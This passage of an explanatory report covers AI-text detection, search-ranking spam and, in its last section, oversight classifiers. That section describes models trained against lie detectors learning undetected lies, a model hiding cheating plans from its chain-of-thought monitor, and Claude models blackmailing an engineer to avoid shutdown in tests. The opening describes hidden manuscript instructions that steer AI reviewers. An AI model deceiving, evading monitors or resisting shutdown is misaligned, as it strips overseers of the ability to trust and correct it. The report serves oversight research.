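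Conferences can distinguish the two in peer review by hiding an instruction in a manuscript that makes a language model put a particular phrase or citation in its review. Wang and colleagues cite tests in which hidden citations turned up in 98.6% of machine-written reviews, and ICML, another AI conference, used hidden markers in 2026 to catch reviewers who used AI after agreeing not to. This test doesn't depend on style, so making the review sound human doesn't defeat it. It works only because reviewers give the model a document that the conference controls, and a social network has no such document.

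Only one of these experiments, Tabach's *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), directly tested the threat of a detector. Tabach had 21 people write short opinion pieces with a chatbot and warned 12 of them that a detector would scan the result. The warning made no measurable difference to the text. Both groups mostly pasted the chatbot's output. On a scale where 1 means an exact copy, the warned writers averaged 0.95 and the others 0.98.

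Judges who saw one text from each group picked the warned writer's text as the human one 54% of the time. Tabach calculates that chance would almost never produce this result, but the calculation treats all 1,999 judgements as independent. The judgements cover only 41 texts, so one or two writers with an unusually natural style could have produced the difference.

The writers also faced no penalties. Tabach cites a study of medical students in which plagiarism fell from 21% to 2% after their school introduced detection software along with penalties. Penalties may therefore matter much more than warnings. But students know they can avoid plagiarism by not copying, while a writer who fears an AI detector may not know what to change.

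For social media posts, the nearest equivalent is GPTZero's finding that the share of LinkedIn posts it flagged stopped rising in July. LinkedIn's own 40% figure is less comparable because it covers only views. A better test would compare how the same people's writing changed on LinkedIn and on another network after LinkedIn announced its penalty in May.

### People who write without AI

Suspicion of AI use gives people a reason to change text they wrote themselves. Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that someone who naturally uses dashes may start cutting them. It is hard to measure how many people do this, because AI adds more dashes to published text than these writers may remove.

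People are also picking up chatbots' vocabulary. Kosch and colleagues cite a study of podcasts that found words associated with ChatGPT became more common in academics' unscripted speech after its release. Someone may therefore write "delve" without AI help because colleagues say it, while newer models are using it less.

The best-documented false positives affect non-native English writers. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. According to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of these essays as AI-generated, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector. The essays that all seven flagged were especially predictable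 to a language model, probably because people with smaller vocabularies choose more predictable words.

Those results are now history, but some free detectors are still very bad at this. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 of them on academic documents that non-native writers had sent to an editing company before ChatGPT came out. They also tested the versions that the company's native-speaking editors sent back. One of the three researchers works for the company. These are the false positive rates for five of the detectors:

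| Detector | Original document | After human editing |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |

RADAR had the highest rates, but it flagged nearly as many documents after a native speaker had corrected them, so those rates don't show a bias against non-native writers. Probably it either flags academic prose in general or has a standard threshold that is wrong for such text. Park and colleagues had no papers by native speakers to compare. MAGE's results are better evidence of a language effect, since editing cut its false positives by more than half. But the same editing increased Fast-DetectGPT's false positives, so writers who pay an editor can't be sure their work will be less likely to be flagged.

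Park and colleagues didn't test commercial detectors, which platforms are more likely to use. Indirect evidence suggests that good detectors rarely flag non-native writers by mistake, at least in scientific writing. The detector used on the cancer journals wrongly flagged 0.22% of abstracts from before ChatGPT. If non-native writers wrote half of those abstracts and every error fell on them, the false positive rate for their abstracts would still be 0.44%.

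Social media posts are a harder case because they are short. After the 2023 study, Turnitin, which sells detection software to schools, reported that its detector made significantly more errors on non-native writing only in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*. Turnitin advises against testing texts that short, but many LinkedIn posts are under 300 words.

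## Can a ranking make better writing pay more than better disguise?

Search engines have faced this problem for much longer than social networks. They usually rank a page rather than block it outright, and its author can keep editing it to move it up.

### What each search penalty produced

Early search engines ranked pages largely by how often they contained the words in the query. Authors responded with keyword stuffing, repeating those words far more than any reader would want. Google, launched in 1998, also ranked pages higher when other pages linked to them. People then built link farms, groups of websites that existed mainly to link to one another or to paying customers.

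By 2010 content farms were paying freelancers a few dollars an article to answer whatever people searched for. Other publishers used article spinners, programs that swapped in synonyms to make copies of one article look different to a search engine. In February 2011 Google released its Panda update, which by Google's count noticeably changed the results for 11.8% of queries. Google had people rate websites on questions such as whether they would trust the site with a credit card, and built a classifier to match their ratings. Weak articles could now lower a whole site's ranking, so the owner of eHow, a large content farm, deleted many of its own, which was a real improvement.

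In 2012, a Google update called Penguin demoted sites with artificial links. Some site owners feared that rivals would point such links at their sites, and within months Google gave owners a way to disown links. Rivals could misuse LinkedIn's slop button in a similar way.

### Did the best-ranked pages have the best text?

In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) repeatedly collected the top 20 results for 7,392 product-review queries, such as "best headphones" and "best anvils", over about a year ending in September 2023. They used Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which shows Google's results.

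On average, higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links, which pay the site a commission when a reader buys something. About 29% of the Startpage results and 42% of the Bing results had at least one, compared with 18% when a basic research search engine ran the same queries on a collection of popular web pages.

Higher-ranked pages were also longer, simpler and more repetitive, which Bevendorff and colleagues take as signs of lower quality. This is fairly weak evidence, because longer texts repeat more words and a simple review can be a good one. The trends are also averages at each rank, so they are little help in judging any single page.

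They classified 45 of the most common sites in the Startpage results by hand, labeling 11 as spam or low-effort review farms and only one as a site devoted to high-quality reviews and real product tests.

Google made eleven substantial ranking updates during the study. Spam sites often vanished within two weeks of an update, but pages full of affiliate links slowly recovered before the next one. By the end, Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam, while vocabulary had become less varied on all the search engines. *User First Intelligence* (2026) lists further updates in August and September 2026.

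### What have researchers measured since?

Machine-written sites are now common in search results. In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) ran 10,000 how-to queries on Bing in 2025 and classified 13.6% of the sites they could test as mostly machine-written. About two-thirds of the queries returned at least one such site in the top 20 results. The true share is probably higher, because their free detector misses text from the newest models.

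The best figures for Google come from Ahrefs, a company that sells tools to search marketers. *Google Doesn't Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content* (Law, 2026) reports that pages rated by Ahrefs' own detector as at least 80% AI text filled 8.4% of first positions and 11.7% of tenth positions. The difference is small, but the comparison leaves out any pages that Google had pushed below tenth place or never listed. In a separate sample, Google had indexed 40% of the heavily AI-written pages, compared with 49% of those with little AI text.

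Law concludes that Google penalises bad content and that AI content is often bad. The data fit that explanation, but they would also fit a mild penalty on machine-like text, or new and little-known sites using more AI. A disguised AI page would count as human-written in all these figures.

Mass production seems to hurt rankings more than machine writing itself does. OMR's *Experiment* (2026) describes a 16-month trial in which purely AI-written articles rose quickly in Google's rankings and then collapsed, much as Mark Williams-Cook's 10,000 video game pages had.

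In forum posts collected in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), some people who lived off search traffic complain that their income has fallen since 2024, which they blame on chatbots and Google's AI summaries. A few are now trying to get chatbots to mention their services.

Companies already sell this as a service. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) mapped a Chinese network of 1,985 accounts that had published about 466,000 promotional articles. On its main platform, ranked product lists grew from 16% of the network's promotional articles in 2024 to 57% in 2025. The researchers then put buyers' questions to nine AI assistants. Of the cited pages they could retrieve, between 4.5% and 20% came from the network, depending on how strictly they attributed pages to it. The answers named the network's clients 52% of the time and the leading brands 68% of the time. Some clients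 might have been named anyway, so the articles' effect is unknown.

### What do authors copy in a ranking contest?

Researchers cannot easily tell why an author changed a page on the open web, so they run ranking contests, in which authors repeatedly edit short documents to rank first for a query.

*Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (Raifer, Raiber and colleagues, 2017) describes a contest in which 52 students competed for course credit on 31 queries over eight rounds. They didn't know the ranking rule, but after each round they saw the ranking and everyone's documents. Losing students gradually made their documents more like the winner's, including in features they didn't know the rule used, such as the share of very common words.

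Raifer and colleagues prove that this is a sensible strategy if a document's score rises with the share of query words up to some best level and then falls. If a document with 3% query words loses to one with 6%, the best level must be above 3%. Using fewer query words therefore can't help, and the smallest change that might win is to move towards 6%.

The copying was so regular that a program could often predict which of the previous round's losers would win next. It classified 88% of the documents correctly without knowing the ranking rule. Predicting that every one of them would lose again would have been correct for 75%.

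Quality declined. Fewer documents were relevant to the query in later rounds, and keyword stuffing increased after the organisers raised the rewards for ranking high. The ranking penalised stuffing only mildly, by giving a stuffed document a 50% chance of swapping places with the one below it.

Language models also copy winners. In *CSP*, Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025) ran 30-round contests between copies of a small model with different personas, such as an English teacher and a professional editor. The models' documents were more alike than those of students in an earlier contest. With Google's Gemma model, only about half of the five documents for each query were still distinct by the end.

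Three people judged whether each top-ranked document was valid, keyword-stuffed or spam. The models' documents averaged 2.3 to 2.7 "valid" votes, compared with about 2.1 for the students'. However, the models' documents were slightly less relevant, and a document that isn't spam may still not be worth reading.

Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) found that students still imitated winners when they could use AI tools, though somewhat less.

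*CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to quality when the ranker is a language model. In each of 20 rounds, a program identified the five features that best distinguished top-ranked documents, such as length or the number of headings. A second model then rewrote some of the losing documents to match those features, with instructions to keep the facts. A third model judged quality.

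Quality stayed about the same in several of the six subject areas and rose in one, but the correlation between resembling a winner and being good weakened in all six. For news, it fell from 0.16 to 0.06. When the rewriting targeted random features instead, the correlation changed much less in the three areas tested.

The correlation was low even at the start, so authors who copied winners never learned much about quality. The platform's ranking also becomes a poorer guide to which documents are good, even if none of them gets worse.

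A search engine might benefit from copying by ranking the right documents first. Goren, Kurland and colleagues (2021), in *Driving the Herd*, studied whether a search engine could steer what authors write this way, and Mordo and colleagues cite their work as showing that it can. But authors copy what they can see. If well-researched posts rank highest, others can copy the number of links much more easily than the research.

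### When does better writing pay more?

In the earlier example of a post that normally gets 10,000 views, a one-cent rewrite recovers 2,400 of them on average. Those views are worth $120 to the consultant who values each at 5 cents.

Suppose the consultant instead spent an hour, worth $30, improving the post. The hour would have to bring in 3,000 extra views to pay as well as the disguise. If disguise recovered nothing, 600 extra views would cover the hour.

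An author who earns $1 per thousand views would need 30,000 extra views to cover the cost of the hour, even if disguise were useless. A ranking can therefore make better writing pay for people who gain a lot from each reader, but hardly for people who sell cheap advertising. Authors, including the consultant, can also improve a post and then disguise it.

What disguise recovers depends on what the platform judges:

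| What the platform judges | Cheapest response | Who is wrongly hit |
|---|---|---|
| Machine origin | Use a humanizer | People whose own writing looks machine-made |
| Sameness across posts | Have a model word each post differently | People who use a standard format or share the same news |
| The account's history or network | Buy an old account, or post less from each one | Newcomers, and colleagues who post about the same thing |
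| Verified sources | Cite real sources that don't support the claim | People writing from experience |
| Reader outcomes | Buy clicks and replies | Authors with small or specialised audiences |
| Watermarks | Use a model that doesn't add one | People who openly use a model that does |

### Penalising sameness

A sameness penalty would have worked well against spammers who sent one message a million times, but it is weaker now that a model can word every copy differently. *The Synthetic Gap*, a Google paper on synthetic video spam, notes that abusers vary their videos enough to avoid being clustered as repetitive, though their accounts still behave alike.

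Encouraging difference can also make writing worse. From the second round on, Raifer's contest rewarded documents for differing from a relevant example that all competitors had received. Students responded by adding noise and irrelevant information, which probably explains part of the fall in relevance. In Mordo's contests, telling the models not to copy one another produced more distinct documents but lower grades for quality and relevance in most rounds.

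*A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* (Ben-Basat et al., 2017) proves that adding some randomness to a ranking can serve readers better than always putting the most relevant document first. Randomness also makes top-ranked documents a less reliable model to copy.

### Judging the account instead of the post

Judging many texts together makes a detector much more accurate. Researchers He and Govindan tested this on websites from 2014 and on copies whose text they had replaced with machine writing. With one page per site, their method wrongly flagged 0.70% of the human sites and missed 15.2% of the machine-written ones. With 15 pages, those figures fell to 0.12% and 1.5%.

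Judging a site by fifteen pages reduces the effect of a single page misjudged by chance. It doesn't help a person whose style always looks machine-made, because the detector will misjudge all fifteen pages. One wrongly flagged site hosted the Bible, which detectors tend to misjudge because it appears so often in language models' training data.

A platform can also look for accounts that work together, which doesn't depend on writing style. Because every promotional article has to name its client, Tang and colleagues searched for the clients' names and looked for accounts that promoted several clients, shared titles or posted about the same client at nearly the same time. In a hand-checked sample of 72 accounts, 92% of those the method picked out did belong to the network. But the method also picked out 51 genuine news outlets that carried sponsored articles, and the researchers had to set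 those outlets aside.

Google has described a similar system for video in *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, by Mathur, Liu and colleagues. The system looks for groups of channels that seem to be under common control and post similar synthetic material. Signs include how fast a channel uploads and whether its videos follow the same template. The system terminates such channels instead of demoting them, so mistakes are much more serious.

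When the system automatically judges that a channel breaks the rules, it is right 92% to 95% of the time. The paper also reports that less than 1% of decisions were later overturned. More than that may have been wrong, because some people who lose a channel unfairly will never appeal, or will appeal and fail.

Mathur and colleagues say that targeting groups protects individual creators who experiment with AI. In an abstract of the same paper, Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026) say the system terminated 50,000 clusters containing 130,000 channels in six months, an average of only 2.6 channels per cluster. Many hobbyists run two or three channels, so the protection may be weaker than it sounds. The full paper gives neither total and refers to test data, so it is unclear how widely Google has used the system.

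Spammers can respond by buying domains with a good history. Bevendorff and colleagues found spam on domains that their original owners had probably sold or lost to hijackers, and on sites that had looked legitimate before switching to mass-produced product lists. But an old domain costs more than a one-cent rewrite, and spammers have to replace it once the search engine catches and penalizes it, just as email spammers have to replace blacklisted addresses.

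### Sources, readers and watermarks

Rewarding verified sources is attractive because adding a good source improves a post, whoever wrote it. But somebody has to check that the source supports the claim, or authors will just add links. A ranker may also fail to value sources. In some of Gao's subject areas, with other features equal, documents with more citations and other such evidence were less likely to rank at the top, though this doesn't prove that the citations lowered their rank.

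Platforms could use a language model to judge quality, but the model might favour machine-written text and so promote posts that the platform's detector penalises. *About Authenticity in Information Retrieval* (Potthast, 2026) reports that language models prefer generated documents to authentic ones when choosing what to retrieve.

A publication can vet authors instead of judging each text. Schneier on Security argues that outlets that want only human writing will have to limit submissions to authors they trust not to use AI. That suits a magazine with a few hundred contributors, but on a social network it would shut out nearly every newcomer.

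Reader outcomes, such as whether people save a post or come back to the author, are closer to what a platform should care about. Fake accounts can produce these too, as they did with "not spam" votes at Yahoo. Outcomes that take time or money to fake, such as replies from long-standing members, should be more reliable than clicks.

A text watermark is a pattern in a model's word choices that software with the right key can recognise but readers can't see. People almost never produce the pattern by chance, so a watermark check rarely flags human writing. Mathur and colleagues point out that malicious users often choose open-source models without such safeguards, or strip out the data that records where a file came from. Rewriting watermarked text with a second model can also weaken the pattern. A penalty based on watermarks would therefore fall mainly on people who weren't trying to hide anything,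 so watermarks make more sense for labelling AI text than for demoting it.

### Should platforms tell authors why they lost reach?

Notifying authors when their posts are flagged would help evaders a great deal. Suppose an author compares a plain style that the platform flags 90% of the time with a disguised one that it flags 30% of the time. If the platform sends a notice for every flag, the author needs about four posts in each style for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. With only view counts, the author would need about 89 posts in each, given the averages and spread assumed in the earlier spam example.

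Secrecy is less useful than those numbers suggest. Raifer's students never learned the ranking rule, but they could see who had won. Social network users can likewise see which posts get the most likes. Authors can also test drafts on a commercial detector, which helps if it resembles the platform's.

The main reason to send notices is that the platform flags some people by mistake. They can't object to a penalty they don't know about, and they may spend months wondering why nobody reads their posts. Their objections would also help the platform, which has no other easy way to find false positives among recent posts. Notices may also improve behaviour, as deletion with a warning did in the Facebook study.

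The EU's Digital Services Act generally requires a platform to give users reasons when it demotes their posts for breaking the law or its own terms, with an exception for deceptive, high-volume commercial content. A platform could argue that ranking a generic post lower is ordinary ranking and not a sanction. That argument is harder to accept when a classifier cuts off nearly all of a post's reach.

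The content of the notice matters too. An author who is told "Your post looked machine-written" has a reason to change the style, whereas one who is told "readers found no specific example in your post" at least has a reason to write a better post. A platform can honestly send the second kind of notice only if it judges posts that way.

Platforms could also send notices less often. A monthly notice that three of an author's eight posts lost reach, with a button to request human review, would alert an honest author to a problem while giving an evader much less information about which edit had worked. An agency with 50 accounts could still work that out by using a different style on each account, so the platform would need to find linked accounts before it could safely give other authors more detail.

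## What happens to a classifier that oversees an AI system when the system is selected against it?

AI developers also rely on oversight classifiers, which are models that flag misbehaviour, such as lying to users or cheating on a task, in the outputs or internal states of another AI system. A developer can use the flags only to find out how the system behaves, or also to decide which outputs it learns from. The second use works much like demotion. It makes misbehaviour rarer, but what remains is mostly the kind the classifier misses.

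### What a filter removes and what it leaves

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are bad. The classifier flags 90 of the bad ones and 9 of the 900 good ones, and the developer throws away everything flagged. Of the 901 outputs left, 10 are bad, so the bad share falls from 10% to 1.1%. But the classifier flags none of the 901, because the developer kept only the outputs that the classifier had passed.

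Before the filtering, the classifier was a good measuring instrument. It flagged 9.9% of outputs, and a developer who knew that it caught 90% of bad outputs and wrongly flagged 1% of good ones could work out the bad share *b* from

0.9*b* + 0.01(1 − *b*) = 0.099,

which gives 10%. The same sum for the 901 kept outputs, with no flags, gives a bad share of minus 1.1%. The two error rates described the original mix of outputs, and filtering changed the mix.

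After filtering with one classifier, a developer can use a held-out classifier to measure what is left. A held-out classifier is used only to measure a system, never to train it, choose it or filter its outputs. Suppose 10 bad outputs and 891 good ones get past the first classifier, and the held-out classifier catches 80% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. It would flag 8 bad outputs and about 9 good ones, and a person who checked those 17 would find the problem. The held-out classifier helps only if its mistakes differ from the first classifier's, because it can't reveal bad outputs that both miss.

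Suppose the developer then trains the model to imitate the 901 kept outputs. If the model copied the mix exactly, the bad share would stay at 1.1%. It could fall further if the model learned to avoid misbehaviour in general, and it would rise if something else in training rewarded the bad outputs. For example, suppose the bad outputs are shortcuts that make a task look finished, and each round of training doubles the odds of a shortcut relative to honest work. The odds start at 10 to 891, and after seven rounds 59% of the outputs are bad, with the classifier still flagging none. The disguised posts in the first section's copying example spread in the same way.

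### Choosing between finished versions

A developer can also keep the classifier out of training and use it only to decide which version of a model to release. This has a weaker form of the same effect, because choosing among existing versions doesn't push any of them towards the classifier's blind spots.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 forum post that surveys the debate over using such classifiers in training, recounts an example by the researcher Matt MacDermott. In it, 90% of the training methods available to a developer produce a misaligned model, meaning one whose aims differ from what the developer intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer tries methods at random and discards every model that fails, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models out of 100 pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer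 instead penalizes failing the test during training, and a small change is enough to get a misaligned model through, nearly every model passes and a model that passes still has only about a 10% chance of being aligned.

The 50% figure depends on the starting numbers. If only 1 method in 100 worked, about 8% of the models that passed would be aligned. The calculation also assumes that the developer picks methods blindly. Real developers build new versions from the ones that scored well, which is closer to training on the score.

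Choosing the version with the best test score makes it look better than it is, even if the classifier is perfect. Suppose 20 versions of an AI system all misbehave on 2% of prompts, and the developer tests each on 1,000 prompts with a perfect classifier. By luck alone, the best-scoring version will appear to misbehave on only about 1.2%. Testing that version on fresh prompts would correct the error, but it wouldn't reveal behaviour that a classifier always misses.

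### How true quality rises and then falls

Goodhart's law predicts that optimising against a proxy will make it less reliable, but not how soon. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how soon this happens with the reward models used to train chatbots. A reward model predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, so its score is a proxy for human judgement. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used one large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller models to imitate its choices. They then optimised answers against a small model's score and checked the results with the gold model.

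They did this in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, a language model writes *n* answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. These formulas fitted the results:

best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

- *R* is the average gold score, with the original model's average set to 0.
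- *d* is the distance from the original model, defined as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. That divergence measures how much the probabilities of different answers have changed.
- α sets how much each unit of distance improves the answers before over-optimisation takes its toll.
- β sets how quickly that improvement wears off.

The values of α and β depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, using natural logarithms, so *d* grows very slowly with the number of answers. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the first formula gives:

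| Answers to choose from | Distance *d* | True quality *R* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 150 | 2 | 1 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| About 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Choosing the best of 22,000 answers is no better here than choosing the best of six. Quality peaks at *d* = α/2β under the first formula and at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) under the second. The proxy score keeps rising past the peak, so a developer who watches only that score sees what looks like steady progress.

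The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they stayed reliable under more selection. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing.

Gao and colleagues also worked out what regular retraining of the proxy should achieve. Suppose a developer covers the distance *d* in *k* equal steps and trains a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and distances add up, each step contributes (*d*/*k*)(α − β log(*d*/*k*)), and the total is

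*R* = *d*(α − β log *d* + β log *k*).

Retraining therefore adds β*d* log *k*. Going from one reward model to two adds as much as going from eight to sixteen, so the benefit per retraining shrinks quickly. The researchers derived this result but did not test it, and they expect it to fail when the steps become very small.

The formulas have two limits that matter for oversight. The gold model stood in for human judgment, so the formulas leave out answers that fool both the proxy and people. The language models of 2022 were also too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that the formulas may not hold for models that can.

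Some newer methods skip the reward model and train directly on people's choices between pairs of answers, so there is no separate classifier to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with half the error of a simple quadratic curve.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add the amount of training data. In their model, the improvement over the original system can never exceed

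σ √(2 · min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}).

Here σ is the spread in quality among possible answers, *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows, *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and *p* is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms in the brackets sets the limit. Once *K* passes the logarithm, moving the model further can't raise the limit and risks over-optimisation.

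More data raises the data limit only slowly. If *p* is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by 37%. Aouad and colleagues tested proxies trained on this range of data, again with a large model in place of people. Achievable quality grew about as slowly as the theory predicts, though for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well. A developer who wants to optimise much harder against an oversight classifier can't expect labelling somewhat more examples to make that safe.

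### Training with a lie detector

Gao's reward models measured general quality. Cundy and Gleave studied a true oversight classifier in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025). The classifier looks for signs of lying in a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. They used frontier language models to write 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a true answer and a false one. In one example, an entertainment app has recommended unsuitable content to children, the finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the false answer is no.

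The set-up imitates a company with cheap reviewers, who prefer lies they don't notice to true answers, and expensive reviewers, who check whatever the detector flags. An undetected lie earns 2 points, a true answer 1 and a detected lie −1, so the rewards favour lies that get past the detector.

They trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 in two ways. In the first, the model writes several answers to each question and training reinforces those that score best, so the model can discover which lies pass. In the second, it learns only from the fixed pairs of answers. These are the results for three of the trained models:

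| How the model learned | Lies the detector caught beforehand | Lies among the model's answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| From its own answers | 57% | 93% |
| From its own answers | 95% | 8% |
| From fixed pairs | 82% | 15% |

For models that learned from their own answers, the change was abrupt, and they lied most of the time when the classifier caught fewer than roughly 70% of lies.

That threshold is surprisingly high, because lying at random scores better than telling the truth only if the detector catches fewer than a third of lies. If it catches 70%, a lie picked at random scores 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1 points on average, compared with 1 for the truth. The models must have learned to tell lies that the detector misses. Spammers who could test Lowd and Meek's filters likewise found out what would get through.

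The detector still had some use, however. Most of the lies from the model in the first row scored below the threshold used in training, but many scored well above true answers. A lower threshold would have caught many of them but also produced more false positives. Likewise, in the earlier example with 1,000 outputs, a developer who looked at the scores of the 901 kept outputs, and not just at the flags, might find some of the 10 bad ones near the threshold.

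Cundy and Gleave also varied the strength of a KL divergence penalty, which limits how far training can move the model from its starting point. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers. Under the weakest penalty, every answer followed the same template, much like the repetitive text from models trained hard against AI-text detectors. With a detector that caught about 90% of lies, the strength of the penalty mattered much less.

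This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues, who found that such a penalty did not improve true quality at any given distance from the starting model and only stopped training sooner. But stopping sooner helps if lies that pass the detector are further from the starting model than honest answers are. The penalty works only if the starting model is honest, as this one mostly was, because a strong penalty would also keep a dishonest model close to where it began.

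Raising the detector's catch rate from about 68% to 91% also raised the share of true answers wrongly flagged from 0.1% to 1%, and expensive reviewers have to check every flag. The experiment used simulated reviewers, one dataset and models of at most 8 billion parameters, and it counted only direct contradictions of the background facts as lies. Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend with model size. They expect larger models to be easier to read but quicker to learn from the few lies that a good detector misses.

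They advise using a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, training on fixed examples, keeping the model close to a trusted one, and holding back other monitors to check for evasion. High accuracy may not be enough without the other precautions. In *How RL Design Determines Whether a Correctness Probe Is Safe*, a Stanford course project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to recognise the model's correct solutions. The probe's AUROC on new examples was 0.982, but the model's performance collapsed when they added the probe's score to the reward.

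### Training on cases like the test

A test of an AI system can lose its value in the same way as a classifier. Anthropic has tested its Claude models with fictional dilemmas in which a model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes several attempts to stop such behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of cases on average across three of these tests.

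They first had Claude write thousands of similar dilemmas and used another model as a judge to keep only the responses in which the assistant behaved well. Training on about 10,000 of these responses reduced misbehaviour only to 15%. The filter had removed the bad behaviour the judge could detect, but most of the problem remained in the trained model.

Training on responses that explained the ethical reasons for behaving well reduced misbehaviour on the test much further, to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer overall.

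Anthropic saw something similar in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was trained on such dilemmas, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations far from the training examples, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

Training on a different dataset improved scores on both the test and the audits. In this dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, so the assistant never has a chance to misbehave in the way the test measures. It matched the best result from the test-like dilemmas with about 3 million tokens (word fragments) instead of 85 million, and the model trained on it did best on an older version of Anthropic's broad alignment audit. This model's good score on the blackmail test is stronger evidence because the model was not trained on anything like the test.

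The quality of the advice mattered a lot. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training.

The experiments can't show that the audits catch every problem. Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic's methods can't yet rule out situations in which a model would take catastrophic action on its own. Still, they could tell a narrow fix from a broad one only because they had audits that didn't resemble the training examples.

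### Should oversight classifiers stay out of training?

AI safety researchers disagree about whether developers should ever train a model on the output of a classifier that oversees it. They disagree most sharply over classifiers that use the model's activations or its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering.

Opponents of training against a detector, including Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2022, argue that it produces some better behaviour and some bad behaviour that is harder to detect. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls training on the tools used to inspect a model "the most forbidden technique". *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* repeated the warning in February 2026 about Goodfire, a company that uses interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) to guide training.

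In a comment quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, Bronson Schoen points out that a developer who trains on a model's answers can still check its chain of thought, and one who trains on the chain of thought can still check its activations. A developer who trains on activations has nothing further back to check. If the bad behaviour seems to disappear after that training, the activations may just have become harder to read. Schoen also expects companies to use any method that seems to work until somebody proves that it hides misbehaviour, which he thinks puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

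The best-known evidence that training a model against a monitor teaches it to evade the monitor comes from OpenAI, which in 2025 trained a model on coding tasks while penalising it whenever its chain of thought revealed a plan to cheat. The model kept cheating but stopped revealing the plan. Josh Levy objects that the monitor had access only to the model's reasoning, not its actions, so hiding the plan was probably easier than giving up cheating. His objection is fair, but it is a stronger argument for improving the monitor than for relying on a monitor.

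John Wentworth goes further and opposes training on outputs that merely look good to a judge. His position is consistent, but it would rule out most of the methods companies now use to make chatbots helpful and honest. His alternative is to understand a model well enough to write the right aims into it directly, which nobody yet knows how to do.

By contrast, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that all training optimises some proxy for good behaviour. If training on answers is acceptable, he sees no reason in principle to rule out training on activations. Some goals may even be easier to specify using activations, such as getting a model to do the right thing for the right reason rather than only because it knows someone is watching.

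Nanda's best argument is that training tends to find whatever is easiest to learn. If a model can do well only by defeating the classifier, the classifier has to be extremely robust. But if the model can do equally well by behaving properly, the classifier only has to be harder to defeat than good behaviour is to learn. Nanda is defending research on this kind of training, and doesn't claim that companies should already use it on their best models. He also doubts that interpretability is a reliable test yet, and says there is no lie detector he trusts.

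Nanda worries more about retraining a probe periodically during training than about training against a fixed one. After training against a fixed probe, a developer can probably train a new one that still works. Repeated retraining closes each gap the model finds, so it may eventually produce a model that no probe can read. Retraining was the only defence against spam that worked for Lowd and Meek, but a spam filter only has to block today's spam. An oversight classifier also has to leave the developer able to find out what the system is doing.

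The strongest results suggesting that a classifier can keep working when a model is trained against it come from Goodfire, which sells this approach. Its paper *Features as Rewards* trained probes to recognise false claims in the activations of Gemma 3, an open Google model, and used the probes' scores as a reward. The complete system produced 58% fewer false claims, and the probes worked as well on the trained model as on the original.

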